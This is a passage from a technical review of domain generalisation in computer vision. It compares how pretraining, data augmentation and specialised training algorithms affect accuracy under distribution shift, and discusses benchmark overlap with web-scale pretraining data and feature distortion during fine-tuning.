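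Wiles and colleagues conclude that, contrary to the DomainBed results, there has been progress over ERM, but both studies find that domain generalisation algorithms add little. The studies differ in how they treat pretraining and augmentation. DomainBed gives them to nearly every network, including those trained with ERM, whereas Wiles and colleagues count them as methods and compare them with a network that has neither.

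The rankings also varied between datasets. With unseen data, pretraining came first on the four datasets of simple objects, but augmentation and domain-adversarial training did better on the tumour slides. On the wildlife photographs, the best models were a vision transformer and a four-layer perceptron, both trained from scratch. The perceptron's architecture includes no information about how pixels are arranged, so models may score well on that dataset mostly by predicting the most common classes.

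No single augmentation always helped. Augmenting colour was essential on two of the simple datasets, where colour was the attribute that shifted, but it lowered performance on the tumour slides. When the training set was smaller, heuristic augmentation did poorly, while pretraining and learned augmentation still helped. Every method also scored almost perfectly when the task was changed from naming the shape of an object in an unfamiliar colour to naming the colour of an unfamiliar shape.

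Several other differences could have affected the ranking. On the simple datasets, the pretrained network received images enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels, while the others received them at 64 or 96 pixels, so some of its advantage there may come from the enlargement. Learned augmentation needs the attribute's value for every training image. The baseline also differs from plain ERM because it samples rare attribute values more often. Wiles and colleagues mostly added one technique at a time, so their results cannot show whether the gains from different techniques are additive.

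### Seven pretrained networks and five training procedures

Liu and colleagues combined each of seven pretrained networks with each of five training procedures. They trained each of the 35 combinations five times on each of four WILDS datasets and three times for each of DomainNet's six test domains, for a total of 1,330 models.

Each network is a ResNet-50 or a vision transformer. Some were pretrained on labelled images from ImageNet-1k, the usual version, or ImageNet-21k, which has 14.2 million images in 21,841 classes. The others were pretrained on ImageNet-1k images without labels, either by matching altered views of the same image (MoCo) or by filling in hidden patches (MAE).

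The five procedures are ERM with ordinary augmentation, ERM with mixup, ERM with GroupMix, GroupDRO and CORAL. All five use the ordinary augmentation. Mixup also blends random pairs of training examples:

$$x' = \lambda x_1 + (1-\lambda)x_2, \qquad y' = \lambda y_1 + (1-\lambda)y_2$$

where $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. If $\lambda$ is 0.7, a gull and a sparrow become an image that is 70% gull, with a label that is 70% waterbird and 30% landbird.

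GroupMix, which Liu and colleagues introduced, multiplies each label in the blend by a weight that depends on the size $n_j$ of the example's group:

$$g_j = \frac{e^{C/\sqrt{n_j}}}{\sum_k e^{C/\sqrt{n_k}}}$$

With $C = 10$, one of the values they tried, a waterbird on land in the Waterbirds dataset gets a weight of 0.45 and a landbird on land gets 0.14.

Liu and colleagues started with each benchmark's default network. The table gives worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds, worst-region accuracy for the satellite images (FMoW), accuracy at a new hospital for the tumour slides (Camelyon) and macro F1 at new cameras for the wildlife photographs (iWildCam).

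| | Waterbirds | Satellite images | Tumour slides | Wildlife photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, no augmentation | 63.7 | 34.8 | 70.8 | 32.0 |
| ERM, ordinary augmentation | 80.7 | 34.8 | 82.0 | 32.2 |
| ERM, mixup | 82.6 | 36.8 | 91.8 | 32.8 |
| ERM, GroupMix | 85.0 | 39.0 | 92.7 | 31.9 |
| GroupDRO | 91.4 | 30.8 | 68.4 | 23.9 |
| CORAL | 79.4 | 31.7 | 59.5 | 32.8 |

On the tumour slides, ordinary augmentation added 11 points and mixup another 10, though the two lower ERM scores varied by about 7 points between runs. On the wildlife photographs, augmentation added almost nothing. Outside Waterbirds, the GroupDRO and CORAL scores appear to come from the benchmark's own runs, which did not use the added augmentation. ERM's large lead over them on the tumour slides therefore reflects augmentation more than the algorithm.

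The 35 combinations allow a fairer comparison because every procedure uses the same basic augmentation. The next table shows the gap in points between the best and worst averages for each dataset.

| | Seven pretrained networks | Five procedures | Procedures without GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 7.8 | 5.6 | 3.8 |
| Satellite images | 4.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Tumour slides | 12.1 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
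| Wildlife photographs | 13.2 | 19.0 | 1.5 |
| DomainNet | 9.2 | 8.3 | 1.9 |

Apart from GroupDRO, the choice of procedure mattered much less than the choice of network. However, the comparison covers seven networks and five procedures, and results tend to spread more widely when there are more options. On the tumour slides, most of the spread across networks also comes from the ResNet-50 pretrained with labels on ImageNet-1k. Without it, the spread shrinks to 3.8 points.

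The best kind of pretraining depended on the type of image. MAE had the highest average on the tumour slides and satellite images, but the lowest on the wildlife photographs. Liu and colleagues suggest that recognising animals requires features learned from object labels, while tissue and satellite images have no dominant object.

The benefit of a larger pretraining set depended on the architecture. With ERM and ordinary augmentation, moving from ImageNet-1k to ImageNet-21k raised the vision transformer's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 76.3% to 88.5%, but changed its scores on the wildlife photographs and DomainNet by less than half a point. The ResNet-50 gained 2.2 points on Waterbirds and almost 9 on each of the other two. The ResNet results fit the rule that pretraining helps most with new kinds of input, while the transformer results show the opposite pattern. The transformer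 comparison is less confounded, because the two ResNets were trained with different recipes. Even so, ImageNet-21k has more images and finer classes, and either could be responsible.

GroupDRO had the best score on Waterbirds with six of the seven networks. It averaged 88.0%, against 82.5% for ERM with ordinary augmentation. Its lead was 10.7 points with the network that did worst under ERM and 4.1 points with the one that did best, so better pretraining narrowed the gap but did not close it. On the wildlife photographs, GroupDRO scored 18.0, about half of ERM's 35.4. Each of the 323 camera locations in that dataset counts as a group, so a few unusual locations may dominate the worst-group loss.

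CORAL beat ERM with ordinary augmentation on the wildlife photographs with six of the seven networks, by 1.5 points on average. On DomainNet, its average lead of 0.2 points depends entirely on the ImageNet-21k transformer, which scored 52.1% with CORAL and 47.4% with ERM. (The paper prints a CORAL average of 45.7%, but its individual results average 46.1%.)

Mixup added 10 points to the default network's score on the tumour slides, but with these networks it averaged 90.6%, against 91.1% for ordinary augmentation. Three of its seven scores are identical to CORAL's, including the standard deviations, probably because of a copying error. With the other four networks, mixup beat ordinary augmentation by only 1.6 points.

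### Group labels inside standard training

Part of ERM's success on Waterbirds comes from group labels. Liu and colleagues used them to sample the training images so that all four groups appeared equally often in each batch. The rise from 63.7% to 80.7% therefore probably reflects this balancing as well as flips and crops. Average accuracy fell from 97.0% to 93.6%, as we would expect from balancing.

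*Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) also reports a large gain from ImageNet-21k, but its accuracies are much lower. Its vision transformer reached 49.4% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds when pretrained on ImageNet-1k and 69.9% when pretrained on ImageNet-21k. The corresponding figures from Liu and colleagues are 76.3% and 88.5%. Balanced batches may explain much of the difference, though the studies also differ in tuning.

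Liu and colleagues' summary lists ERM's best result on Waterbirds as 92.6%, equal to GroupDRO's best. ERM's 92.6% comes from a variant of GroupMix that relies on group labels a second time, because it uses group sizes to set how much of each image goes into the blend. In the main comparison, ERM's best score is 91.5% with GroupMix and 88.5% without it, and even the 88.5% relied on balanced batches.

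*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* separates the algorithm's effect on the representation from its effect on the final layer. On Waterbirds, ERM had a worst-group accuracy of 68.8% and GroupDRO 90.6%. After last-layer retraining on group-balanced data, ERM reached 91.1% and GroupDRO 90.0%. On every dataset tested, the specialised methods' advantage over ERM shrank to at most 1 to 2 points. GroupDRO's advantage therefore seems to come mainly from how the final layer weights the features, since ERM learns features of about the same quality.

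### Do the gains add up?

Jeon and colleagues used the same three kinds of shift as Wiles and colleagues, but trained each method both from scratch and from ImageNet weights. This shows how pretraining and augmentation interact. The bottom row of the next table averages the results of their 12 specialised methods, including GroupDRO and IRM. All the methods use a ResNet-18.

| Average accuracy (%) | Controlled datasets, from scratch | Controlled datasets, pretrained | Real-world datasets, from scratch | Real-world datasets, pretrained |
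|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet-18 | 62.4 | 81.5 | 53.9 | 61.6 |
| Four heuristic augmentations | 69.8 | 83.7 | 51.2 | 68.3 |
| Twelve specialised methods | 62.7 | 79.7 | 49.0 | 64.5 |

On the controlled datasets, augmentation added 7.4 points for models trained from scratch but only 2.2 for pretrained models, so the benefits of augmentation and pretraining partly overlap. On the real-world datasets (wildlife, satellite and tumour images), augmentation lowered performance by 2.7 points for models trained from scratch but raised it by 6.7 for pretrained models. One possible reason for the drop is that training stopped after at most 10,000 steps, which may be too few for a network to learn from scratch on heavily altered images.

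The controlled training sets had only 49 to 1,600 images, which favours pretraining. Pretraining improved plain training by 19.1 points on the controlled datasets, but by only 7.7 on the real-world ones.

The specialised methods did worse than heuristic augmentation in every column, and worse than the plain network in two of the four. With pretraining, the best specialised method on the controlled datasets was L2D, which scored 82.6%, below the average for heuristic augmentation. L2D generates altered training images, so it is close to augmentation. Architecture also mattered, since a plain pretrained vision transformer scored 70.9% on the real-world datasets, the highest of any trained model.

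### Newer pretrained networks

Results with newer networks strengthen the case for pretraining. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025) reports that plain fine-tuning of DINOv2 beat all earlier robustness methods on MetaShift, while the same architecture pretrained on ImageNet did not. But a DINOv2 network was still much less accurate on photographs of birds with unfamiliar backgrounds (68.4%) than on ordinary bird photographs (91.6%).

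Stronger networks also leave less for specialised methods to improve. *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (2026) found that other recent methods often add almost no accuracy, or reduce it, when the pretrained network is strong. The paper's own method, which uses text to filter out domain-specific features, still improved every network tested. *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Calibration* (2023) found that larger networks and larger pretraining datasets gave better results under shift, and that networks with generic training transferred better than those tuned closely to ImageNet-1k.

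Augmentation can still help a model with strong pretraining. In *PULSE* (2025), which fine-tunes DINOv2 to outline parts of the heart in medical scans, the score for overlap with the correct outline was 81.9% in the best configuration but below 60% without augmentation. For tissue images, *Domain Generalization in Computational Pathology* (2023) found that ERM with stain-colour augmentation outperformed the domain generalisation algorithms, two of them only narrowly. Wiles and colleagues found that generic colour changes hurt performance on tumour slides, so the kind of colour change seems to matter.

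An algorithm can also make better use of the same augmentation. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes two uses of a learned image transformation on Colored MNIST. Adding the transformed images to ERM's training data improved significantly on the baselines. Constraining the model to make the same prediction for an image and its transformed version scored more than 20 points higher than adding the images.

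### Which factor matters for which shift?

The table combines the results of Wiles and colleagues with those of Liu and colleagues. "More data" means ImageNet-21k instead of ImageNet-1k, and the algorithm column compares each method with ERM using ordinary augmentation.

| Shift | Pretraining | Augmentation | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation (Waterbirds) | more data adds 12 points for a transformer, 2 for a ResNet-50 | learned augmentation does best on simple images; on Waterbirds, flips and crops are confounded with balancing | GroupDRO adds 5.5 points |
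| Rare groups (satellite images) | more data adds 2 to 3 points | ordinary augmentation adds nothing, mixup 2 points | half a point or less |
| New hospitals (tumour slides) | more data adds 4 to 8 points | 11 points, and 10 more from mixup, with the default network | less than a point either way |
| New locations (wildlife photographs) | more data adds 9 points for a ResNet-50, nothing for a transformer | almost nothing | CORAL adds 1.5 points, GroupDRO halves the score |
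| New styles (DomainNet) | more data adds 9 points for a ResNet-50, nothing for a transformer | ordinary augmentation not tested separately; mixup costs about a point | CORAL makes little difference, GroupDRO costs 8 points |

### What would a cleaner experiment need?

None of these studies varies all three factors while keeping everything else the same. Liu and colleagues used augmentation with every pretrained network in their main comparison, and Jeon and colleagues did not combine heuristic augmentation with the specialised algorithms.

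A cleaner experiment would use one architecture at one image size. It could cross three levels of pretraining (none, ImageNet-1k and a larger dataset) with three levels of augmentation (none, flips and crops, and a targeted augmentation) and three algorithms (ERM, GroupDRO and CORAL). Each of the 27 combinations would need the same tuning budget and the same rule for choosing settings. Group-balanced sampling should be a separate factor, because ERM uses group labels when it is trained that way.

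Experiments should also vary the number of labelled examples. In the aerodynamics experiments of Pochinapeddi and colleagues, pretraining reduced the error in predicted lift for new wing shapes by 29% with 1,000 simulations, but by less than 2% with all 36,412.

Computation is not the main obstacle to testing all 27 combinations. With two amounts of labelled data, 20 hyperparameter settings and five repetitions, the tests would require training 5,400 networks per dataset, or 27,000 for five datasets. Testing each combination with and without balanced sampling would double that to 54,000, still fewer than Wiles and colleagues trained.

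*SIFT* (2026) is a small example of such a design. It studies a system that checks whether a language model's written reasoning is faithful, and tests every combination of two architectures, two training objectives, and ensembling or no ensembling, with four random seeds for each. It attributes 50% of the improvement to ensembling, 37.5% to the objective and 12.5% to the architecture. Such percentages are meaningful only if the effects are roughly additive. In Jeon and colleagues' real-world results, augmentation lowered performance by 2.7 points without pretraining and raised it by 6.7 points with pretraining, so no single percentage could describe its contribution.

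## Do the benchmarks favour pretrained models and standard training?

The usual benchmarks favour pretrained models, because web-scale pretraining data contain many images like those in the supposedly unseen test domains. This overlap does not explain why standard training (ERM) matches specialised methods, since all of them normally start from the same pretrained network. Most benchmarks also favour ERM because a model that relies on a spurious feature loses little accuracy on them.

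### Drawings in CLIP's training data

ImageNet Sketch tests whether a model that learned from photographs can recognise drawings. CLIP, however, learned from hundreds of millions of captioned web images, which include many drawings. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) searched LAION-400M, the public image collection behind an open version of CLIP. It contained near-copies of 3.1% of the ImageNet Sketch images, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet's training set. Zero-shot accuracy was up to 69% on sketches with a near-copy in LAION and 35% on those with no close match.

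They then tested whether such images explain CLIP's results. For each test sketch, they removed every LAION image that resembled it more closely than any ImageNet training image did, which took out 8.3 million of about 200 million images. Retraining CLIP on the rest lowered its accuracy on ImageNet Sketch from 50.2% to 44.8%. Going by the trend for models trained only on ImageNet, a model with the same ImageNet accuracy as the retrained CLIP would score about 14%, so close matches explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

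The removal left many other drawings in the data, so a model tested on a sketch of a dog could still have learned from sketches of cats. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, therefore removed the whole domain. They labelled thousands of images by hand and trained classifiers to separate photographs from renditions, such as sketches, paintings and clip art. They found that at least 6.4% of the images in the earlier study's pruned dataset were renditions.

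They used the classifiers to build a training set of 57 million images that are almost all photographs, and trained CLIP on it from scratch. For comparison, they trained CLIP on two other sets of the same size. They also removed images of the wrong kind from the test sets.

| Training images (57 million each) | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
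| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random LAION images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

When the training data contained no renditions, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half. The relative loss was about the same with 4 million training images as with 57 million, so adding more photographs would probably not remove it. Only an estimated 8% to 14% of the random images were clearly renditions, although many others mixed the two styles. On shifts that did not change the style, such as photographs from unusual viewpoints, the model trained only on photographs was about as robust as ordinary CLIP.

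This result qualifies the rule that pretraining helps most with new kinds of input. Sketches are new relative to the ImageNet photographs used for fine-tuning, but CLIP had already seen sketches in pretraining. Much of what looks like extrapolation therefore comes from having similar images in the pretraining data, and we should expect a smaller benefit for inputs that are missing from both datasets. CLIP still learned something about drawings from photographs alone, since models trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions.

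### Does ERM's rank depend on ImageNet labels?

ImageNet, like web-scale data, can overlap with the test data. Several of DomainBed's test domains consist of ordinary photographs, and most networks tested on them have already learned from ImageNet's photographs and labels. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) looked for signs of this overlap by using ERM for both linear probing, which relies heavily on the pretrained features, and full fine-tuning, and comparing the results.

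On Office-Home, linear probing of an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 scored 67.9% and full fine-tuning 65.5%. On PACS, linear probing scored slightly higher than fine-tuning when the test domain was photographs (97.7% to 97.4%) but much lower when it was sketches (45.9% to 77.1%). In general, linear probing did relatively better when the test domain looked more like ImageNet. Yu and colleagues conclude that supervised pretraining leaks information about the test domains.

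They recommend that researchers start from random weights or from self-supervised pretraining, which uses unlabelled images. They also recommend testing each trained model on several unseen domains, because tuning a model to several domains at once is harder. In one experiment on NICO++, a dataset of objects in varied contexts, choosing settings on the test data raised accuracy by 1.26 points with one test domain and by 0.72 with three.

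Yu and colleagues reran ten algorithms with these changes. MoCo-v2 and MoCo-v3 are self-supervised methods, and the number in brackets is each algorithm's rank among the ten.

| Average accuracy (%) | ResNet-50, ImageNet labels, old protocol | ResNet-50, MoCo-v2 | Vision transformer, MoCo-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAD | 72.9 (1) | 69.0 (1) | 73.8 (1) |
| CORAL | 70.9 (2) | 67.8 (3) | 71.9 (3) |
| ERM | 69.6 (6) | 65.7 (6) | 71.8 (5) |
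| RSC | 69.0 (7) | 67.9 (2) | 72.0 (2) |
| GroupDRO | 67.6 (8) | 64.9 (10) | 71.3 (8) |

ERM stayed in the middle of the ranking. CORAL's lead over it grew from 1.3 to 2.1 points with the self-supervised ResNet, but was only 0.1 with the transformer. Yu and colleagues emphasise that some algorithms changed rank, but many of the differences are tiny. With the transformer, only 0.4 points separate second place from seventh. SWAD came first every time, including when the networks started from random weights. SWAD is ERM with weight averaging, so its success is arguably a success for standard training.

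Self-supervised pretraining may not reduce leakage as much as Yu and colleagues suggest. MoCo also learns from ImageNet's photographs, so the overlap in images remains. With MoCo-v2, linear probing on Office-Home fell to 43.4%, well below full fine-tuning at 57.3%. Yu and colleagues interpret this as less leakage, but it could also mean that self-supervised features separate classes less well. Their comparison of algorithm rankings is better evidence. The ranking with networks trained from scratch correlated at about 0.6 with the self-supervised rankings and 0.26 with the supervised one, though ten algorithms are too few for precise estimates.

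### Images that CLIP already matches to their labels

A more detailed test looks at individual images instead of whole domains. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which learn to give an image and its caption similar vectors. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, use this to measure how well CLIP connects a test image $I$ with its correct label $T$, written as a phrase such as "a photo of a dog":

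$$\text{alignment score} = \cos\theta = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Here $u$ is the image encoder's vector for $I$ and $v$ is the text encoder's vector for $T$, both before any fine-tuning, and $\theta$ is the angle between them. Teterwak and colleagues scored the images in DomainBed's five non-MNIST datasets with a vision transformer pretrained on LAION-400M. They discarded images scoring below 0.15, because many were mislabelled, and images scoring above 0.4, because they often contained the label as text.

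They split the remaining images at 0.21, roughly where the accuracy of fine-tuned models starts to rise. They call the images above this threshold "in-pretraining" and those below it "out-of-pretraining". The second name can mislead, since CLIP may have seen many similar images in pretraining without learning to connect them with the right word.

Alignment predicted accuracy after fine-tuning much better than similarity to the nearest LAION image did. When Teterwak and colleagues split the datasets by alignment, the accuracy gap was at least 24 points for every method they tested. When they split the datasets by image similarity, accuracy averaged 76.2% on the more similar images and 69.9% on the less similar ones. On VLCS, accuracy was higher on the less similar images.

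This is probably because a similar image helps only if its caption is relevant. A web photograph of a dog might be captioned with the name of a rescue centre, which teaches CLIP little about the word "dog". Similarity to the labelled training images, whose labels are always relevant, did predict accuracy well on Office-Home. Another, simpler reason is that CLIP classifies an image zero-shot by choosing the label with the highest alignment, so the alignment score partly measures whether CLIP already classifies the image correctly. The score therefore shows how much fine-tuned models depend on what CLIP learned, but not whether the pretraining data included the test domain.

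The next table shows average accuracy on unseen domains. CLIPood limits how far fine-tuning moves the network from the original CLIP by averaging old and new weights and using CLIP's text encoder in the loss. The upper bound comes from a model that was also trained on data from the test domain.

| Accuracy (%) | Well aligned | Poorly aligned | Unsplit data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | 79.0 | 48.1 | 71.5 |
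| ERM | 71.1 | 47.0 | 65.5 |
| CORAL | 70.6 | 45.8 | 65.0 |
| ERM with weight averaging | 79.8 | 53.0 | 73.6 |
| MIRO | 81.7 | 52.4 | 75.0 |
| MIRO with weight averaging | 84.1 | 57.2 | 77.7 |
| CLIPood | 84.7 | 57.1 | 78.1 |
| Upper bound | 91.0 | 75.8 | 86.8 |

Every method did much worse on the poorly aligned images. Some of these images are hard, since the upper bound also drops by 15 points. Others have wrong labels, including 23% of a sample from Terra Incognita with scores between 0.15 and 0.20. But CLIPood's gap to the upper bound also grows, from 6.3 points on well-aligned images to 18.7 on poorly aligned ones. Much of this increase comes from Terra Incognita. Without that dataset, the gap grows from 0.4 points to 7.6.

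Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mainly exploit pretrained features rather than learn new ones that generalise. Their counts for PACS support a milder version of this conclusion, because fine-tuning did teach the network something useful for images that were poorly aligned after pretraining. On these images, fine-tuning with CLIPood corrected 62 of CLIP's 160 zero-shot errors and introduced only 15 new ones. On well-aligned images, it corrected 70 errors but introduced 179. However, the training domains could not replace pretraining. A ResNet-50 trained on them from scratch, with weight averaging, reached an average of only 28.0%.

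On the unsplit data, fine-tuning with ERM was 6 points worse than not fine-tuning, and CLIPood beat ERM by 12.6 points. This lead is much larger than any in the original DomainBed comparison, but the methods were not tuned with a common search. Each ran with its authors' recommended settings, and ERM used the default settings of MIRO's code. Fine-tuning CLIP with unsuitable settings can damage its features, so a search might have helped ERM considerably. The ERM++ recipe averaged 76.9% on the same five datasets with a CLIP network, though that experiment differed in other ways too.

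The methods well ahead of ERM in the table average weights or protect the pretrained features. CORAL, which does neither, was slightly worse than ERM on both kinds of image. So pretraining on web data here favours methods that preserve what the network learned from it, rather than plain ERM.

### Is overlap a flaw if deployed models have it too?

One reply to the objection about overlap is that deployed models use the same kind of pretraining. If a developer needs to classify drawings, the drawings in CLIP's training data help. Teterwak and colleagues describe CLIP pretraining as the more realistic setting for this reason. Yu and colleagues recommend the strongest available pretrained weights when the goal is high accuracy on the new domain, and weights with less leakage only when the goal is to judge how well an algorithm generalises from its training domains.

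The reply is convincing when the deployment data are as common on the web as the benchmark's images. Clip art is common there, and most of DomainNet's clip art is well aligned. The reply is less convincing for wildlife-camera images such as those in Terra Incognita, where CLIP scored 33.2% zero-shot and CLIPood scored 58.5%, compared with an upper bound of 92.4%. The same may be true of a hospital's private scans. Developers working with such data can infer little about the accuracy to expect from a high average over PACS and Office-Home.

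*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (Son, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) built a harder test by fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet and testing it on 33 other datasets. It scored each dataset by how unfamiliar its images and class names were compared with ImageNet's. The more unfamiliar the dataset, the less fine-tuning improved on zero-shot accuracy (a correlation of −0.76). On the most unfamiliar datasets, every method that fine-tuned the whole network did worse than zero-shot CLIP. When the two kinds of unfamiliarity were scored separately, the improvement correlated with that of the class names (−0.61) but barely with that of the images (−0.10). The test therefore seems to measure the difficulty of new classes more than that of new visual domains.

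Son and colleagues also tried to make CLIP forget DomainNet. They trained its image encoder until a classifier could not tell DomainNet images from random noise, and continued ordinary training on 595,000 captioned images to preserve other knowledge. Zero-shot accuracy on DomainNet's sketches fell from 57.9% to 45.5%. Accuracy on ImageNet also fell, from 54.2% to 48.8%, so the forgetting was not very selective.

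They then fine-tuned the altered CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on the artworks in ImageNet-R. Ordinary fine-tuning (ERM) scored 52.6%, about the same as zero-shot, while CLIPood scored 45.8% and MIRO 33.2%. Both specialised methods had scored far higher than ERM in the DomainBed results above. Overlap may therefore have benefited these methods more than it benefited ERM, as we would expect if they work by preserving pretrained features. The comparison with MIRO is less certain because MIRO used a new linear classifier, whereas ordinary fine-tuning kept CLIP's text encoder.

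Son and colleagues' specialised method, CLIP-DCA, did improve on ordinary fine-tuning in this setting. It trains one output to recognise an image's style and another to classify the object using information unrelated to style. It learns about style from 4,096 generated images in 512 styles. CLIP-DCA averaged 52.1% over the 33 datasets, against 49.0% for ordinary fine-tuning and 47.5% for domain-adversarial training, when all three also trained on the captioned images. The generated images and their style descriptions helped very little without the part of the loss that separates style from class.

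### When a spurious feature does too little harm

Overlap mainly affects tests on new kinds of input. Tests of spurious correlation have another problem, which *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) calls misspecification. A benchmark is misspecified if a model can use every correlation in the training data, including the spurious ones, and still do well on the test data. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) explains the term in plain language.

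Salaudeen and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on spurious features. In essence, the shift has to make those features harmful, not just less useful. Suppose a digit's shape gives the right label 75% of the time in both training and test data, while its colour gives the right label 90% of the time in training and 80% in the test data. A model that relies on colour loses 10 points under this shift but still beats one that relies on shape, so ERM would score higher by using the spurious feature. Relying on colour becomes a disadvantage only when colour is right less than 75% of the time.

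When the conditions hold, accuracy on the line disappears, so better accuracy on the original distribution no longer reliably means better accuracy under shift. A benchmark that shows the line fails the test, but the absence of a line isn't enough to pass, because noise or unstable training could also scatter the results.

Salaudeen and colleagues audited datasets from DomainBed and WILDS and found that most still show the line. They conclude that ERM's high scores on these datasets are not evidence of robustness to spurious correlations. Only a few datasets were well specified. According to Stanford HAI, they also found that spurious correlations are a concern in Civil Comments, the toxic comments dataset. This fits the earlier WILDS results, where specialised methods improved on ERM for toxic comments but generally not elsewhere.

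Colored MNIST's third domain clearly meets the condition, since colour matches the label only 10% of the time there. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) shows how much the result depends on the training domains. Adding a training domain in which colour matches the label 70% of the time left accuracy on the reversed domain far below accuracy on the others. When the added domain was one in which colour is mostly wrong, accuracy on the worst domain came much closer to the rest.

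Other datasets test only part of the problem. *Spawrious* (2023) points out that Waterbirds and CelebA contain spurious correlations but no unseen test domain. The WILDS satellite images differ in region and year, but the test set does not reverse a correlation from training. Spawrious was designed to combine an unseen domain with a spurious correlation.

*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* created a benchmark that does penalise ERM, by adding artificial spurious correlations to clinical data and reversing them at test time.

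In this 2021 study, specialised methods improved significantly on ERM only when the spurious correlation was extreme. ERM then relied on it completely and did worse than chance on data where the correlation was reversed. Even then, the specialised methods performed far below a model trained without the spurious feature.

### How common are harmful reversals?

In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that the line can result from pooling test examples of very different kinds. They developed a search method, OODSelect, to find subsets that don't follow it. Their argument challenges one way the existing benchmarks could be defended, which is that they show the line because real shifts rarely turn a useful correlation into a harmful one. If that were so, ERM's good results would be a fair guide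 to practice.

Salaudeen and colleagues found subsets of widely used benchmarks in which models with higher accuracy on the original distribution had lower accuracy under shift. Some made up more than half of the test set. A search for such subsets will tend to find some, so their existence alone proves little. But chance is a less likely explanation given their size and the finding that the images in them have a common meaning. Teney, Lin and colleagues also report negative relations on real data in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*.

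Harmful reversals are easiest to imagine in medicine. Stanford HAI describes a set of lung images in which patients with a collapsed lung often had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that looks for the tube would score well on similar images but miss the untreated patients who still need a diagnosis. Salaudeen and colleagues suggest looking for natural events, such as a pandemic, that change these correlations, and using those events to build benchmarks. They also advise against averaging over datasets, because an average can hide the few datasets on which ERM fails.

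Benchmark practice has changed slowly. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* credits NICO++ with showing that earlier datasets covered only a narrow range of shifts. Yet *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) still evaluates methods on PACS, Office-Home, Terra Incognita and DomainNet. On PACS, it lists 83.8% for ERM, 83.5% for CORAL and 87.3% for the best method.

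A harder test does not necessarily favour specialised methods either. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tests classifiers that detect malicious prompts to language models, using whole datasets held out from training. Seven remedies, including domain-adversarial training and reweighting, changed the results by −1.75 to +0.7 points, and none closed a gap of 8.4 points. The search for good settings was not exhaustive, but some features that identified a prompt's dataset also identified malicious content, so removing them also discarded useful information.

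## How should a pretrained model be fitted to a new task?

When the shift introduces new kinds of input, it is usually best to train the final layer first, then fine-tune the whole network, and to average weights during training. None of this requires domain labels. When the problem is a spurious feature, the remedy is to fit the final layer or the whole network to data with balanced groups. This requires group labels, though sometimes only for a small validation set.

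### How full fine-tuning damages good features

Fine-tuning can make a pretrained network worse, as Teterwak and colleagues found for CLIP. Ananya Kumar and colleagues offer an explanation in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. They study a network with two linear layers. The representation $B$ turns an input $x$ into features, and the final layer $v$ turns them into a prediction $v^\top Bx$. Pretraining supplies $B$, but $v$ starts at random or at zero because the task is new.

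Let $X$ contain the training inputs, one per row, and $Y$ their labels. With squared loss, the gradient for the representation is

$$\nabla_B = 2\,v\,(XB^\top v - Y)^\top X$$

The term in brackets contains the prediction errors. A random final layer makes large errors, so the representation changes a lot before the final layer becomes useful. Because of the factor $X$, the features do not change along any direction perpendicular to all the training inputs. The network ends up with new features in the directions that the training data cover and old features elsewhere, but only one final layer for both.

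For example, suppose the pretrained network computes a single feature, $0.9x_1 + 0.9x_2$, and the correct prediction is twice this feature. In the training data, $x_2$ is always zero. The final layer's weight starts at zero.

| | Final weight | Feature after training | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | | | $1.8x_1 + 1.8x_2$ |
| Linear probing | 2 | $0.9x_1 + 0.9x_2$ | $1.8x_1 + 1.8x_2$ |
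| Full fine-tuning | 1.2 | $1.5x_1 + 0.9x_2$ | $1.8x_1 + 1.08x_2$ |

Both methods fit the training data perfectly. With small steps, gradient descent keeps $v^2 - b_1^2$ constant, where $b_1$ is the feature's weight on $x_1$. This difference is −0.81 at the start, and the only positive solution with $v b_1 = 1.8$ is $v = 1.2$ and $b_1 = 1.5$. Part of the required growth occurs in the representation, so the final weight $v$ reaches only 1.2 and the effect of $x_2$ is 40% too small.

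Early stopping would not help, because the final weight rises from 0 to 1.2 and never reaches 2. Kumar and colleagues prove this more generally. If the test inputs vary in enough directions absent from the training data, full fine-tuning has some error under the shift at every point in training, even when the pretrained features are perfect. With perfect features, linear probing has no error under the shift. On the original distribution, full fine-tuning does better if the features are imperfect, because linear probing cannot correct them.

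In the linear theorem of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, the pretrained weights stay unchanged in directions that the training data do not cover. This result shows that the pretrained features of a two-layer network also stay unchanged in those directions, but that fine-tuning fits the final layer to different features.

### Linear probing, then fine-tuning

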